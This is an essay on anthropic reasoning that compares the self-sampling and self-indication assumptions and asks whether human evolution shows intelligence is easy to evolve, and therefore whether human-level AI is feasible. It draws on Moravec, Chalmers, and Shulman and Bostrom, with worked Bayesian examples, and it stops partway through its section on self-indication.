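# Self-sampling and self-indication: what human evolution tells us about how easily intelligence evolves

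## The argument from human evolution to artificial intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, starting from creatures that had no nervous system. The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence is that people, who do have foresight, should therefore be able to build something comparable. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have used this argument to support the claim that human-level AI (systems that match or exceed people in virtually every kind of thinking) is possible, and often the stronger claim that it will arrive before long.

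Anyone able to consider the argument from human evolution belongs to a species that evolved intelligence, and this would be true even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion. Whether the argument is sound depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers still disagree about that.

### Moravec's and Chalmers's versions

An early version of the argument appears in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay the computer scientist Hans Moravec (1976) wrote at Stanford. AI had by then disappointed many of its early enthusiasts, and Moravec blamed the hardware, which he estimated was a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match a nervous system at tasks like seeing. To persuade readers that the goal was reachable, he pointed out that octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately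 from vertebrates, since their last common ancestor had only a primitive net of nerves, and that crows and ravens do with one part of the brain what mammals do with another. He also argued that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version is not impossibly difficult, because evolution and technology are essentially the same process, in which many trials produce a few successes that become parts of larger things.

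He then made a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and once engines had enough power for their weight, engineers surpassed the birds within a few decades. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. The comparison is more useful for showing that artificial intelligence is possible than for predicting when it will arrive, since people had watched birds for thousands of years before they could fly.

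*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note on what seems to be an earlier draft, survives in the Stanford files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. It sees no guarantee that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and objects that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". That is a reason not to copy the brain merely because evolution settled on it. It is a much weaker objection to the inference that people can create intelligence because evolution did, since a designer with more options than evolution is, if anything, better placed to succeed.

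The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defined "before long" as "within centuries". Defeaters are anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. He supported premise 2 by arguing that evolution works without any prior intelligence, and that people, who can use theirs, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster.

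Chalmers saw several ways to resist the argument: evolution might have had supernatural help, followed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He responded by writing "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that someone who believes in extraordinary luck has to deny premise 1. This makes premise 2 easier to accept, but premise 1 is no longer just a plain fact of natural history. It now also claims that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, and the existence of humans may not be enough to support that.

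### Two arguments with a shared premise

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) mainly examines whether that further claim has any support. It begins by separating two arguments that the slogan "evolution did it, so we can" combines.

One is the argument from problem difficulty. It treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not all that hard, whatever method engineers end up using:

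1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

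The other is the argument from evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary or genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. The argument has the same premises 1 and 2, plus the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to apply, within a human timescale, as much selection as nature applied to our ancestors. The conclusion is that engineers who run such programs will get results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

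The extra premise about computing power is demanding. Shulman and Bostrom judged that directly re-running the evolution of nervous systems would still be infeasible after another century of steady growth in computer speed, so the argument needs search methods that use far less computation.

The argument from problem difficulty avoids that requirement but relies on a vaguer premise 3, that engineers should find easy what evolution found easy. In his lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treated evolution's performance as an upper bound on difficulty. Evolution explores small random changes near what already exists, whereas people can use theory and planning, and have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are relatively hard for evolution. He also noted that people have less time and fewer resources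 than evolution had, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

Shulman and Bostrom were wary of relying on human ingenuity in this argument. Optimism about engineers needs its own evidence, which evolution can't supply. Too much optimism also makes evolution irrelevant, because someone who expects AI researchers to solve even extremely hard problems has no need to ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The argument therefore matters to people who trust engineers to solve a moderately hard problem but doubt that they could solve an extremely hard one.

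Both versions of the argument fail without premise 2. If evolving intelligence was extremely hard, the problem-difficulty version gives no evidence that engineers face a tractable problem. The evolutionary-algorithms version is weaker still, because anyone re-running evolution would have to simulate an enormous number of planets before one produced intelligence.

### Easy and hard evolution

Premise 2 can seem obviously true, since evolution produced intelligence on the only inhabited planet anyone has examined, which suggests that it wasn't very hard. Shulman and Bostrom described two scenarios to show what the premise rules out.

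If intelligence evolves easily (their "Non-hard Intelligence"), simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful and easy to find, so a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours. Human-level intelligence then develops on most planets that have life.

Under hard evolution ("Hard Intelligence"), workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs so much luck that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ life-bearing planets ever produces human-level intelligence. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if hard evolution were true, one would expect intelligence to exist only in a universe far larger than the part we can see. Some cosmological theories do describe a universe that large, or an infinite one.

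Each scenario combines a claim about algorithms with a claim about planets, and one can be true without the other. Intelligence might be rare in the universe because complex cells are rare, but that would matter little to programmers, who don't need to build cells. Shulman and Bostrom made a similar point about the chemistry that powers living cells, which nobody has to reinvent because computers run on electricity. Rarity should worry engineers only if the rare steps concern thinking.

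There are also many possibilities between the two scenarios. If intelligence arises on one life-bearing planet in a million, re-running evolution would take on the order of a million Earth histories. That would require a great deal of computation, but far less than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ Earth histories would. The extreme figure is useful because it makes the logical problem easy to see.

### Updating by odds

Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives a precise way to ask how strongly the existence of humans favours the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve over the hypothesis that it is hard. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A prior is the credence a person has in a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is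 true.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, use a medical screening test. Suppose that 0.5% of people have a disease. The test comes out positive for 99% of those who have it, and also, wrongly, for 2% of those who do not. Before the test, the odds that a randomly chosen person is ill are 0.005 to 0.995, or 1 to 199. A positive result is 0.99/0.02, or about 50, times as probable if the person is ill as if the person is healthy. The rule is then a single multiplication:

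posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Fifty times 1/199 is about 1/4, so the odds that the person is ill are now about 1 to 4, or a credence of roughly 20%. The positive result was strong evidence, but the person is still probably healthy because the disease is so rare.

The evidence favours the hypothesis if the ratio in the middle is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1. For example, if a faulty batch of tests comes out positive for everybody, ill or healthy, the ratio is 1, and a patient who tests positive learns nothing about whether they are ill.

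### Sonar and the observer selection effect

Bats and dolphins navigate by echolocation, or biological sonar. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them, and then learns that Earth has it. This observation is 100 times as probable if sonar evolves on all such planets, so the odds move from even to 100 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis, as Shulman and Bostrom calculated. Someone who started at ten to one against it would end at ten to one in favour.

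This works because humans could have existed even if bats and dolphins had no sonar. Zoologists on a planet without it would have noticed its absence and had some reason to think it rare.

Because sonar evolved on Earth, we might infer that it is roughly what four billion years of evolution on a typical life-bearing planet should produce. Shulman called this inference "sensible" but the matching inference about intelligence "suspect", because 100% of evolved civilisations will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however difficult that was. A naive observer, Shulman suggested, would treat the two cases alike.

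This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can only be seen where there are observers to see it. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, illustrates the more ordinary selection effects found in statistics with a telephone poll, which only reaches people who have telephones. If the pollster asked those people whether they owned a telephone, all of them would say yes, and the pollster would learn nothing about how common telephones are.

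There would be no such bias if astronomers picked one distant life-bearing planet at random and found a civilisation on it. That discovery would have a probability above one half if intelligence evolves easily and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ if it does not, so the likelihood ratio would overwhelmingly favour easy evolution. Premise 2 seems obvious because it treats Earth as if it had also been drawn at random from all the planets with life. But human beings study Earth because they evolved on it. If Earth is instead a typical member of the much smaller class of planets with civilisations, both hypotheses make the presence of intelligence certain, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the observation favours neither hypothesis.

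Bostrom points out in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* that people born in a space colony would still trace their origin to a planet where intelligent life evolved, so leaving the home planet would not remove the selection effect.

The same selection effect applies to everything that intelligence needed along the way. Shulman and Bostrom list the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics as things that could have required extraordinary luck, since observers will find all of them in their past however improbable they were. The effect is weaker or absent for features outside the human line of descent and for the timing of events. Moravec's octopuses and crows are therefore better evidence than his general principle. The principle is sound enough for wings, because people could have existed and found that no other animal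 had them. It fails for human intelligence, and so does the analogy with flight, because the existence of human beings does not show that thinking is easy to evolve in the way that birds showed that flying is not very hard to evolve.

The objection doesn't affect the claim that intelligence is physically possible, which one example proves. It also doesn't show that intelligence was hard to evolve. A likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change a person's credence that intelligence evolves easily, and they may have good grounds for that credence other than the fact that humans evolved.

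Chalmers later accepted the force of this point in *The Singularity: A Reply*, granting that one can normally dismiss extraordinary luck as improbable but cannot do so here. He still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously. But because of this worry and another about the complexity of evolutionary history, he demoted it to "a secondary role", behind the argument that engineers will eventually be able to simulate a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

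That demotion may go further than the objection requires. The ratio of 1 came from treating Earth as a random planet among those with civilisations, a choice about how to reason that needs defending. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, as people usually apply it to this question, the bare fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis, but under the self-indication assumption it overwhelmingly favours easy evolution.

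## Self-sampling: why our own existence says little

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in some set, called your reference class. This is the general rule behind treating Earth as a typical planet among those with civilisations. The reference class might be all human beings or all intelligent beings that evolved, and SSA alone does not determine which.

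The cosmologist Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, began this way of reasoning and in 1983 applied it to how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The philosopher John Leslie developed it further and gave an example. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. You have an emerald and don't know which century you live in. Leslie advises betting on the later century, because if everyone with an emerald bet on the earlier one, five thousand people would lose and three would win.

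The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, gave the rule its name and its usual wording, in which "as if" is important. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had described a person's location as "picked at random" from those of all intelligent observers, and Bostrom objected that this suggests some mechanism did the picking. SSA needs no such mechanism. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare it to a game show with a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant who knows nothing more can give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone rolled a die to place the prize.

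### The formula and God's Coin Toss

To apply SSA, take each way the world might be and count two things. Let r be the number of observers in your reference class in that world, and let n be the number of them who are in your situation, meaning that their evidence is indistinguishable from yours. If you are equally likely to be any of the r observers, the probability that you would have the evidence you do have is n/r. That is the likelihood of the world, and the usual Bayesian rule then gives

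new credence in a world ∝ prior credence × n/r

where ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a case called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people and know the setup, but you cannot see your room number or communicate with anyone else. Everybody who exists is in the same position, so n/r is 1 whether the coin landed heads (10/10) or tails (1,000/1,000), and your credence in heads should stay at one half.

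Now you learn that your room is one of the first ten. If the coin landed heads, all ten people would learn this, and n/r is still 1. If it landed tails, only ten people in a thousand would, and n/r is 1/100. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 for heads, a credence of about 99%. Learning your exact room number would not change these odds, since the ratios would be 1/10 and 1/1,000, which also differ by a factor of 100.

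SSA favors worlds where a larger share of people see what you see, not worlds that merely contain more people. That share depends on the reference class. If the class included only people who had found themselves in the first ten rooms, r would equal n either way, and the discovery would give you no evidence about which world you were in. This is one reason philosophers argue about reference classes.

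### Reasons to reason this way

Bostrom begins his defence of SSA with a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win. If they all hold the same credence, any figure other than 90% would let a bookmaker offer them bets that are certain to lose the group money.

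Most people accept this, but the number of prisoners is fixed, whereas easy and hard evolution imply very different numbers of observers. Bostrom therefore adds a case in which a machine tosses a fair coin in the dark. Depending on the result, it creates either one man with a black beard or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The machine has created you, and when the lights come on, you see that your beard is black.

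It is tempting to keep your credence at one half, on the grounds that the coin was fair. But before the lights came on you knew that a white beard would prove that there were two men. If one possible discovery would raise your credence in two men, the other has to lower it, or your beliefs are incoherent. SSA gives the size of the drop. The value of n/r is 1 in the world with one man and 1/2 in the world with two, so your credence that there are two men falls from one half to one third. (The starting point of one half is itself in dispute, and someone who accepts the self-indication assumption begins elsewhere.)

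The other part of Bostrom's case comes from cosmology and has the same structure as the problem about evolution. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 degrees. If the universe is large enough, some observers will measure 2.7 degrees even if the rival theory is true, because their instruments are faulty or because a chance fluctuation has produced a brain with false memories. It is therefore nearly certain under both theories that someone measures 2.7 degrees, so this fact cannot help anyone choose between them. But nearly all observers get that reading under the standard theory, and only a tiny fraction do under the rival. SSA uses these shares as the likelihoods of our own reading, so the reading favors the standard theory.

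This is a good argument that scientists need some rule about which observer they should expect to be, but it doesn't show that the rule has to be SSA. The self-indication assumption also favours 2.7 degrees, since the standard theory implies both a greater number and a greater share of observers with that reading.

### Evolution under the rule

Suppose the universe has 10¹¹⁰⁰ life-bearing planets. If intelligence evolves easily, there are something like 10¹¹⁰⁰ civilisations. If it is hard to evolve, with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ on each planet, there are about 10¹⁰⁰. Let the reference class be evolved intelligent beings, and let the evidence be that our species evolved intelligence on its own planet. Every member of the class has that evidence, so n equals r under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even though the number of civilisations differs by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

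Describing our situation in more detail makes no difference by itself. If one civilisation in a billion has a history like ours in some particular way, n/r drops to one in a billion under both hypotheses, and the two numbers cancel. They would fail to cancel only if the difficulty of evolving intelligence affected how common such histories are among civilisations.

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) uses the same ratio, but points out that counting individual observers can be awkward because vast, long-lived civilisations in the distant future would presumably contain most of them. Shulman avoided the problem by sampling civilisations instead of people, a variant he called "SSA-civs". The conclusion about evolution is the same, since every civilisation in the reference class evolved. But if the class included animals that never developed intelligence,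 beings like us would be a much smaller share of it under hard evolution, and our existence would count against hard evolution.

Similar evidence from other species would not help either. Bostrom imagines that people could telepathically ask every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligence evolved on its planet. All of them would say yes, so we could learn nothing from the answers about how easily intelligence evolves unless we also knew how many species had replied and how many planets there were.

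Some philosophers object that this describes the evidence too loosely. In Bostrom's account, Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White hold that we need to explain why intelligence evolved on *this* planet, rather than on some planet. The probability that Earth in particular would produce intelligence is high if intelligence evolves easily and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is hard to evolve, so evidence described in this way would overwhelmingly support easy evolution. Bostrom rejects the description. One reason to agree with him is that if intelligence had evolved on a different planet instead, its inhabitants would have called it "this planet" and found the same thing. Someone could reply that those inhabitants would not have been us, and that our own existence is what needs explaining. This reply has much in common with the reasoning behind self-indication, so it is hard to dismiss without also deciding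 between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.

### How large the universe has to be

The example above assumed enough planets for civilisations to arise even if intelligence is hard to evolve, a condition Bostrom states explicitly. If a hypothesis implied that intelligence was unlikely to evolve anywhere in the cosmos, our existence would count against it.

The formula needs one addition to cover this. In a world without observers both n and r are zero, and 0/0 has no value. But nobody could be in such a world to consider the question, so it should get a weight of zero. Now let N be the number of life-bearing planets and p the chance that intelligence evolves on any one of them. The chance that it fails on a given planet is 1 − p. The chance that it fails on all N planets, if they are independent, is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one civilisation exists is therefore

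1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and this is what our bare existence contributes to the likelihood of p, since n/r is the same in every world that has any civilisations. Brewer and colleagues reach the same expression from a closely related rule.

The likelihood is nearly flat when p is well above 1/N and shrinks in proportion to p when p is well below it. It is 0.99995 when p is ten times 1/N, 0.63 at 1/N, and 0.095 at a tenth of 1/N. Our existence is thus strong evidence that p is not far below 1/N, but it barely distinguishes between values above that.

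In *Beyond Mediocrity*, an analysis of how often life begins, Balbi and Lingam (2023) explain the logic with an urn of red and white balls. If someone draws one ball at random and it is white, that is some reason to think that many of the balls are white. Suppose instead that you are asleep while someone draws ball after ball and wakes you only when a white one comes up. You will certainly see a white ball when you wake, provided the urn has any, so you learn almost nothing about the proportion. But if the person could draw only a hundred balls, your waking up at all would be good evidence against an urn in which one ball in a million is white. The limit on the draws corresponds to the number of planets.

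How much this matters depends on the prior. Suppose someone has no idea how hard it is for intelligence to evolve and spreads their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude of p from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 (a log-uniform prior). Values above 0.001 cover three of these thousand orders of magnitude, so this person starts with 0.3% credence that intelligence evolves on more than one in a thousand life-bearing planets.

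Now let them take their own existence into account in a universe with 10²² life-bearing planets. That is a generous figure for the part of the universe we can see, as it would take about a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion inhabited planets each. Our existence all but eliminates the values of p far below 10⁻²², which held nearly all of the person's credence. What remains covers the top 22 orders of magnitude and a little more, and three of those lie above 0.001. The credence rises to 3/22.25, or about 13%. The same calculation for other numbers of planets gives:

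| Life-bearing planets in the universe | Credence that p exceeds 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 48% |
| 10²² | 13% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 3% |
| 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.6% |
| No limit | 0.3% |

If the universe is infinite, observers exist somewhere however small p is, so learning that we exist doesn't change our credence about p. The selection effect is complete only in that case, or in a universe so large that even the smallest value of p under consideration would produce observers.

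If the universe is no larger than the part we can see, our existence counts against evolution being extremely hard. With 10²² planets and a chance p of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ that intelligence evolves on any one of them, the chance that anyone would exist is about 10⁻⁹⁷⁸. But evolution could be much easier than this and still be impractical for engineers to re-run. If p were 10⁻²⁰, we would expect about a hundred civilisations, so our existence would not count against that value, yet someone re-running evolution would need on the order of 10²⁰ Earth histories to succeed.

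Balbi and Lingam used the same likelihood for the origin of life. With a log-uniform prior that stopped at 10⁻¹⁵, they calculated a 95% lower bound on the probability that life begins on a habitable world. The bound was 1.5% if the Milky Way has only ten habitable worlds and 1 in ten million if it has ten million. A prior that favoured large values gave a bound of at least 5% in every case, and one that strongly favoured tiny values kept it close to 10⁻¹⁵, so the prior mattered more than the evidence. The bounds also depend on counting only the worlds in our galaxy. Observers in other galaxies would ask the same question about themselves, and if N includes their planets too, the log-uniform bound becomes far weaker.

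Nobody knows how large the universe is. In 2002 Bostrom saw good grounds for believing that it is infinite, although he noted that measurements of its density might make this hard to tell. If it is infinite, n and r are both infinite and their ratio is undefined. Applying SSA then also requires a way to measure shares of an infinite population, such as counting observers in larger and larger regions and seeing where the proportion settles.

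Someone who is unsure about the size of the universe ends up much closer to 0.3% than to 13%. Suppose they begin by giving equal credence to a universe with 10²² life-bearing planets and to an unlimited one. Under the log-uniform prior, most values of p would leave the smaller universe without observers, so their own existence favours the unlimited universe by about 45 to 1. Their credence that p exceeds 0.001 is then 0.6%. Even if they begin 90% confident in the smaller universe, it is only 2.5%.

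These results depend heavily on the prior's very wide range. Someone who thought that p could not be below 10⁻³⁰ would start with a 10% credence that it exceeds 0.001. Their existence would leave that credence at 10% in an unlimited universe and raise it to 13% in one with 10²² planets. So the size of the universe would hardly matter, and they would learn very little from their existence in either case.

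### Facts that our existence did not require

SSA is much more informative about facts that could have been different without preventing us from existing, such as the presence of echolocation on Earth. As in the coin toss, n/r is 1 if echolocation evolves on every planet with observers like us and 1/100 if it evolves on 1% of them, which gives the ratio of 100 to 1 that Shulman and Bostrom calculated.

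The conclusion applies to planets that already have observers. Echolocation could be common on those planets but rare among all planets with life, most of which might have nothing more complicated than bacteria. We still can't infer how much luck it took for life to get as far as animals with ears.

Many traits are somewhere between echolocation and the things that intelligence strictly requires. Suppose a trait makes a planet ten times as likely to produce intelligence. If the trait evolves on 1% of life-bearing planets, about 9% of civilisations will have it in their past. If it evolves on all of them, every civilisation will. Finding the trait on Earth then favours the hypothesis that it evolves everywhere by about 11 to 1, whereas the naive calculation would give 100 to 1. The more a trait helps intelligence to evolve, the closer the ratio gets to 1.

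The most relevant facts of this kind concern the minds of other animals, such as Moravec's octopuses and crows. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, tool use and, for their size, more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human beings could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so Shulman and Bostrom count them as evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to this level without extraordinary luck. They also describe several ways in which luck could still have mattered. These animals' brains may work in ways that would not scale up to human-level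 thought, much as a chess program can beat any human player and be useless at everything else. The shared ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth, and it may have had some less visible feature that was both essential to later intelligence and extremely improbable. For example, the eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies look very different, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Finally, no other living species shows that evolution can easily get from a crow's abilities to a human's. However, the lack of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that this last stretch is hard, since the first one may well prevent others from evolving.

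For example, suppose someone gives 40% credence to easy evolution and 60% to hard evolution, and splits the 60% equally among three places for the improbable step: before the wormlike ancestor, between it and crows, or between crows and humans. If the animal evidence rules out the middle possibility and is equally likely under the others, easy evolution rises from 40% to 50%. Someone forecasting AI may care more about the credence that an improbable step came after nervous systems arose, since Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the innovations most relevant to AI date from that period. That credence falls from 40% to 25%. Both changes are useful but modest. Shulman likewise concluded that SSA's likelihood ratios, including those from the timing of human evolution, are not extreme, and that the answer still depends on the credences a person starts with.

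## Self-indication: why the inference to easy evolution returns

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation who would exist if it were true. SSA uses n/r, the share of your reference class that has your evidence. SIA uses n alone:

new credence in a world ∝ prior credence × n

In God's Coin Toss, SIA makes tails 100 times as probable as heads while you know nothing about your room, because a thousand people would be in your position if the coin fell tails and ten if it fell heads. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, the odds become even, because ten people would learn that whichever way the coin fell. SSA gives even odds at the start and 100 to 1 for heads after the discovery, so the two rules differ by a factor of 100 at both points.

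For evolution the factor is far larger, and it brings back the inference that the selection effect seemed to have destroyed.

### A reply to the doomsday argument

SIA comes from a dispute about human extinction. Carter and Leslie had argued, by the reasoning behind SSA, that people underestimate the risk of the human race dying out soon. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) illustrates this argument, which became known as the doomsday argument, with round numbers. About 60 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion, if a disaster comes soon, or 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, your birth rank is 1,000 times more probable with the smaller total, so you should multiply your odds of an early disaster by 1,000.

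The reply is that a thousand times as many people exist if the human race lasts, which makes you a thousand times as likely to exist in that case. The two factors cancel, so the risk of extinction is whatever you would have estimated from the dangers of war, disease and asteroids.

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković write in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that the philosopher Dennis Dieks made this move first, in 1992, though "not very transparently". Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found it independently by 1999. Olum then went further by trying to answer the objections. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković wrote that none of the papers proposing or defending the assumption had defined it precisely, and that Dieks had strong reservations about it.

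The standard name and definition of SIA come from Bostrom, who became one of its main critics. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), he called it the "self-indication axiom" and defined it as the claim that being an observer gives you some reason to believe that the world contains many observers. He found this dubious at first sight but thought it might be the only consistent way to resist the doomsday argument. By 2002 he had changed "axiom" to "assumption" and rejected it, partly because it would let a philosopher settle questions in cosmology without an experiment.

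Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how strongly your existence favors hypotheses with more observers. The cancellation is exact only if the boost is proportional to the number of observers, so that a hypothesis with twice as many gets twice the credence. Philosophers now discuss this version.

*Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, rightly points out that cancelling the doomsday argument is not by itself a good reason to accept SIA.

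### Whether existing is like being chosen

Other arguments for self-indication start from cases where the arithmetic is uncontroversial. In an example from Shulman's slides, a radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of tails, because you were 100 times as likely to get a call if the coin landed tails.

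Olum asked whether coming into existence is like getting such a call. He replaced God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers, each waiting alone. In a random version of the experiment, she tosses the coin and fills the numbered rooms with volunteers picked at random, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. If you find yourself in a room, the odds are 100 to 1 for tails, and they return to even when you learn that your room is one of the first ten, as SIA implies. In a guaranteed version, she has promised you a place and picks nine or 999 others to join you. Being in a room then gives you no evidence about the coin, and learning that your room is one of the first ten favours heads by 100 to 1, as SSA implies.

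Olum thought that God's Coin Toss resembles the random version because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way, which they can't do in the guaranteed version. At most ten people could have a promise that holds however the coin falls, so if a thousand people are in rooms, at least 990 of them started with different information. He argued that to reason as if you had the promise, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you in particular.

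Bostrom objects that you are a random member only of the observers who actually exist, since only they ever consider the question. A volunteer left in the waiting room could know they were there, but nobody can find out that they do not exist.

A thought experiment in Bostrom's own 1996 manuscript suggests that this difference cannot settle the matter alone. An experimenter puts 303 people to sleep in four buildings. Three of the buildings are full, with a hundred people each, and the fourth holds only three people. A die picks one building, and only its occupants wake up. Someone who wakes should be 99% confident of being in a full building, because 300 of the 303 sleepers are in full buildings. If they then find that they are on the second floor, where every building has one occupant, their confidence should drop to 75%. Waking up is evidence that the die picked a full building, even though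 nobody in the experiment could have noticed being asleep.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that this was a poor model for a coin toss that creates everyone there is, because billions of people outside the experiment exist however the die lands. The sleepers are also real people before anyone wakes them. The two sides disagree about whether the calculation should treat people who might have existed the same way as sleepers who might have woken. Olum thinks it should, and much of the resistance to SIA comes from people who find that bizarre.

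### Two ways to state the rule

Shulman and Bostrom present SIA as an addition to SSA. You multiply your prior credence in each world by r, the number of observers in your reference class, and then by n/r, the share of them in your situation. The r's cancel, so you have multiplied your prior by n, the number of observers in your situation. Broadening the reference class increases r but makes your evidence rarer within the class by the same factor, so it doesn't change the result.

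For example, suppose we count planets instead of individuals in the universe of 10¹¹⁰⁰ life-bearing planets. If the reference class is planets with civilisations, r is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times greater under easy evolution and n/r is the same under both hypotheses. If the class is all planets with life, r is the same under both and n/r is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times greater under easy evolution. Either way, the product of r and n/r favours easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. With SSA alone, the answer would depend entirely on which of these classes we used.

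The other formulation does not use a reference class. For each world, you multiply your prior credence by the number of observers in your situation, then rescale so that the credences sum to one. To find which of those observers you are, you divide each world's credence equally among them. Brewer and colleagues describe SIA similarly, as the rule that a person's existence supports the hypotheses that made it more likely, although they prefer a different rule.

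The two formulations always agree, but the direct one makes some results easier to see. In the doomsday argument, one person has your birth rank whether the human race ends soon or lasts, so n is 1 in both cases and the odds don't change. The other formulation reaches the same result through two adjustments by a factor of a thousand that cancel, which can look like a trick for escaping an unwelcome conclusion.

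### How the selection effect cancels

Let N be the number of life-bearing planets and p the chance that intelligence evolves on any one of them, as before, and let q be the chance that a civilisation, once it has evolved, has evidence indistinguishable from ours. The expected number of civilisations in our situation is then N × p × q. If N and q are the same under easy and hard evolution, the odds shift by

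(N × p(easy) × q) / (N × p(hard) × q) = p(easy) / p(hard)

SIA uses the expected number of civilisations because a value of p does not fix the actual number. Some worlds compatible with a given p have no civilisations, some have one and some have many. SIA weights each world by its number of civilisations, and the average of these weights, taken over the probabilities of the worlds, is the expected number. Worlds without observers get a weight of zero, so SIA does not need the special clause that SSA's formula needed for them.

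The odds would shift by the same amount if astronomers picked a life-bearing planet at random and found a civilisation on it. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore reason about Earth as if it were a life-bearing planet picked at random, which the selection effect seemed to rule out.

Under SIA the selection effect remains, and p still drops out of the likelihood when you treat Earth as a random planet with a civilisation. But SIA also weights each hypothesis by the number of civilisations it implies, which is proportional to p, and this puts p back. In this sense SIA "cancels" the selection effect.

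SSA also keeps some of the factor in a small universe. If p is a tenth of 1/N, SSA gives that value a weight of 0.095 and SIA gives it 0.1, which is nearly the same. If p is a thousand times 1/N, SSA's weight has levelled off at 1, while SIA's is 1,000. The rules differ on whether a universe with a thousand civilisations like ours deserves more credence than a universe with one.

For the same reason, the size of the universe matters much less under SIA. N appears in the weight of every value of p and cancels, so 10⁶ planets and 10⁵⁰⁰ planets give the same answer. An infinite universe needs the same fix as under SSA, and the ratio again settles at p(easy)/p(hard).

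### Ten billion dollars against a cent

With Shulman and Bostrom's figures, p(easy)/p(hard) is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who began with equal credence in easy and hard evolution should then consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. A coin would have to land heads about 3,300 times in a row to provide evidence that strong.

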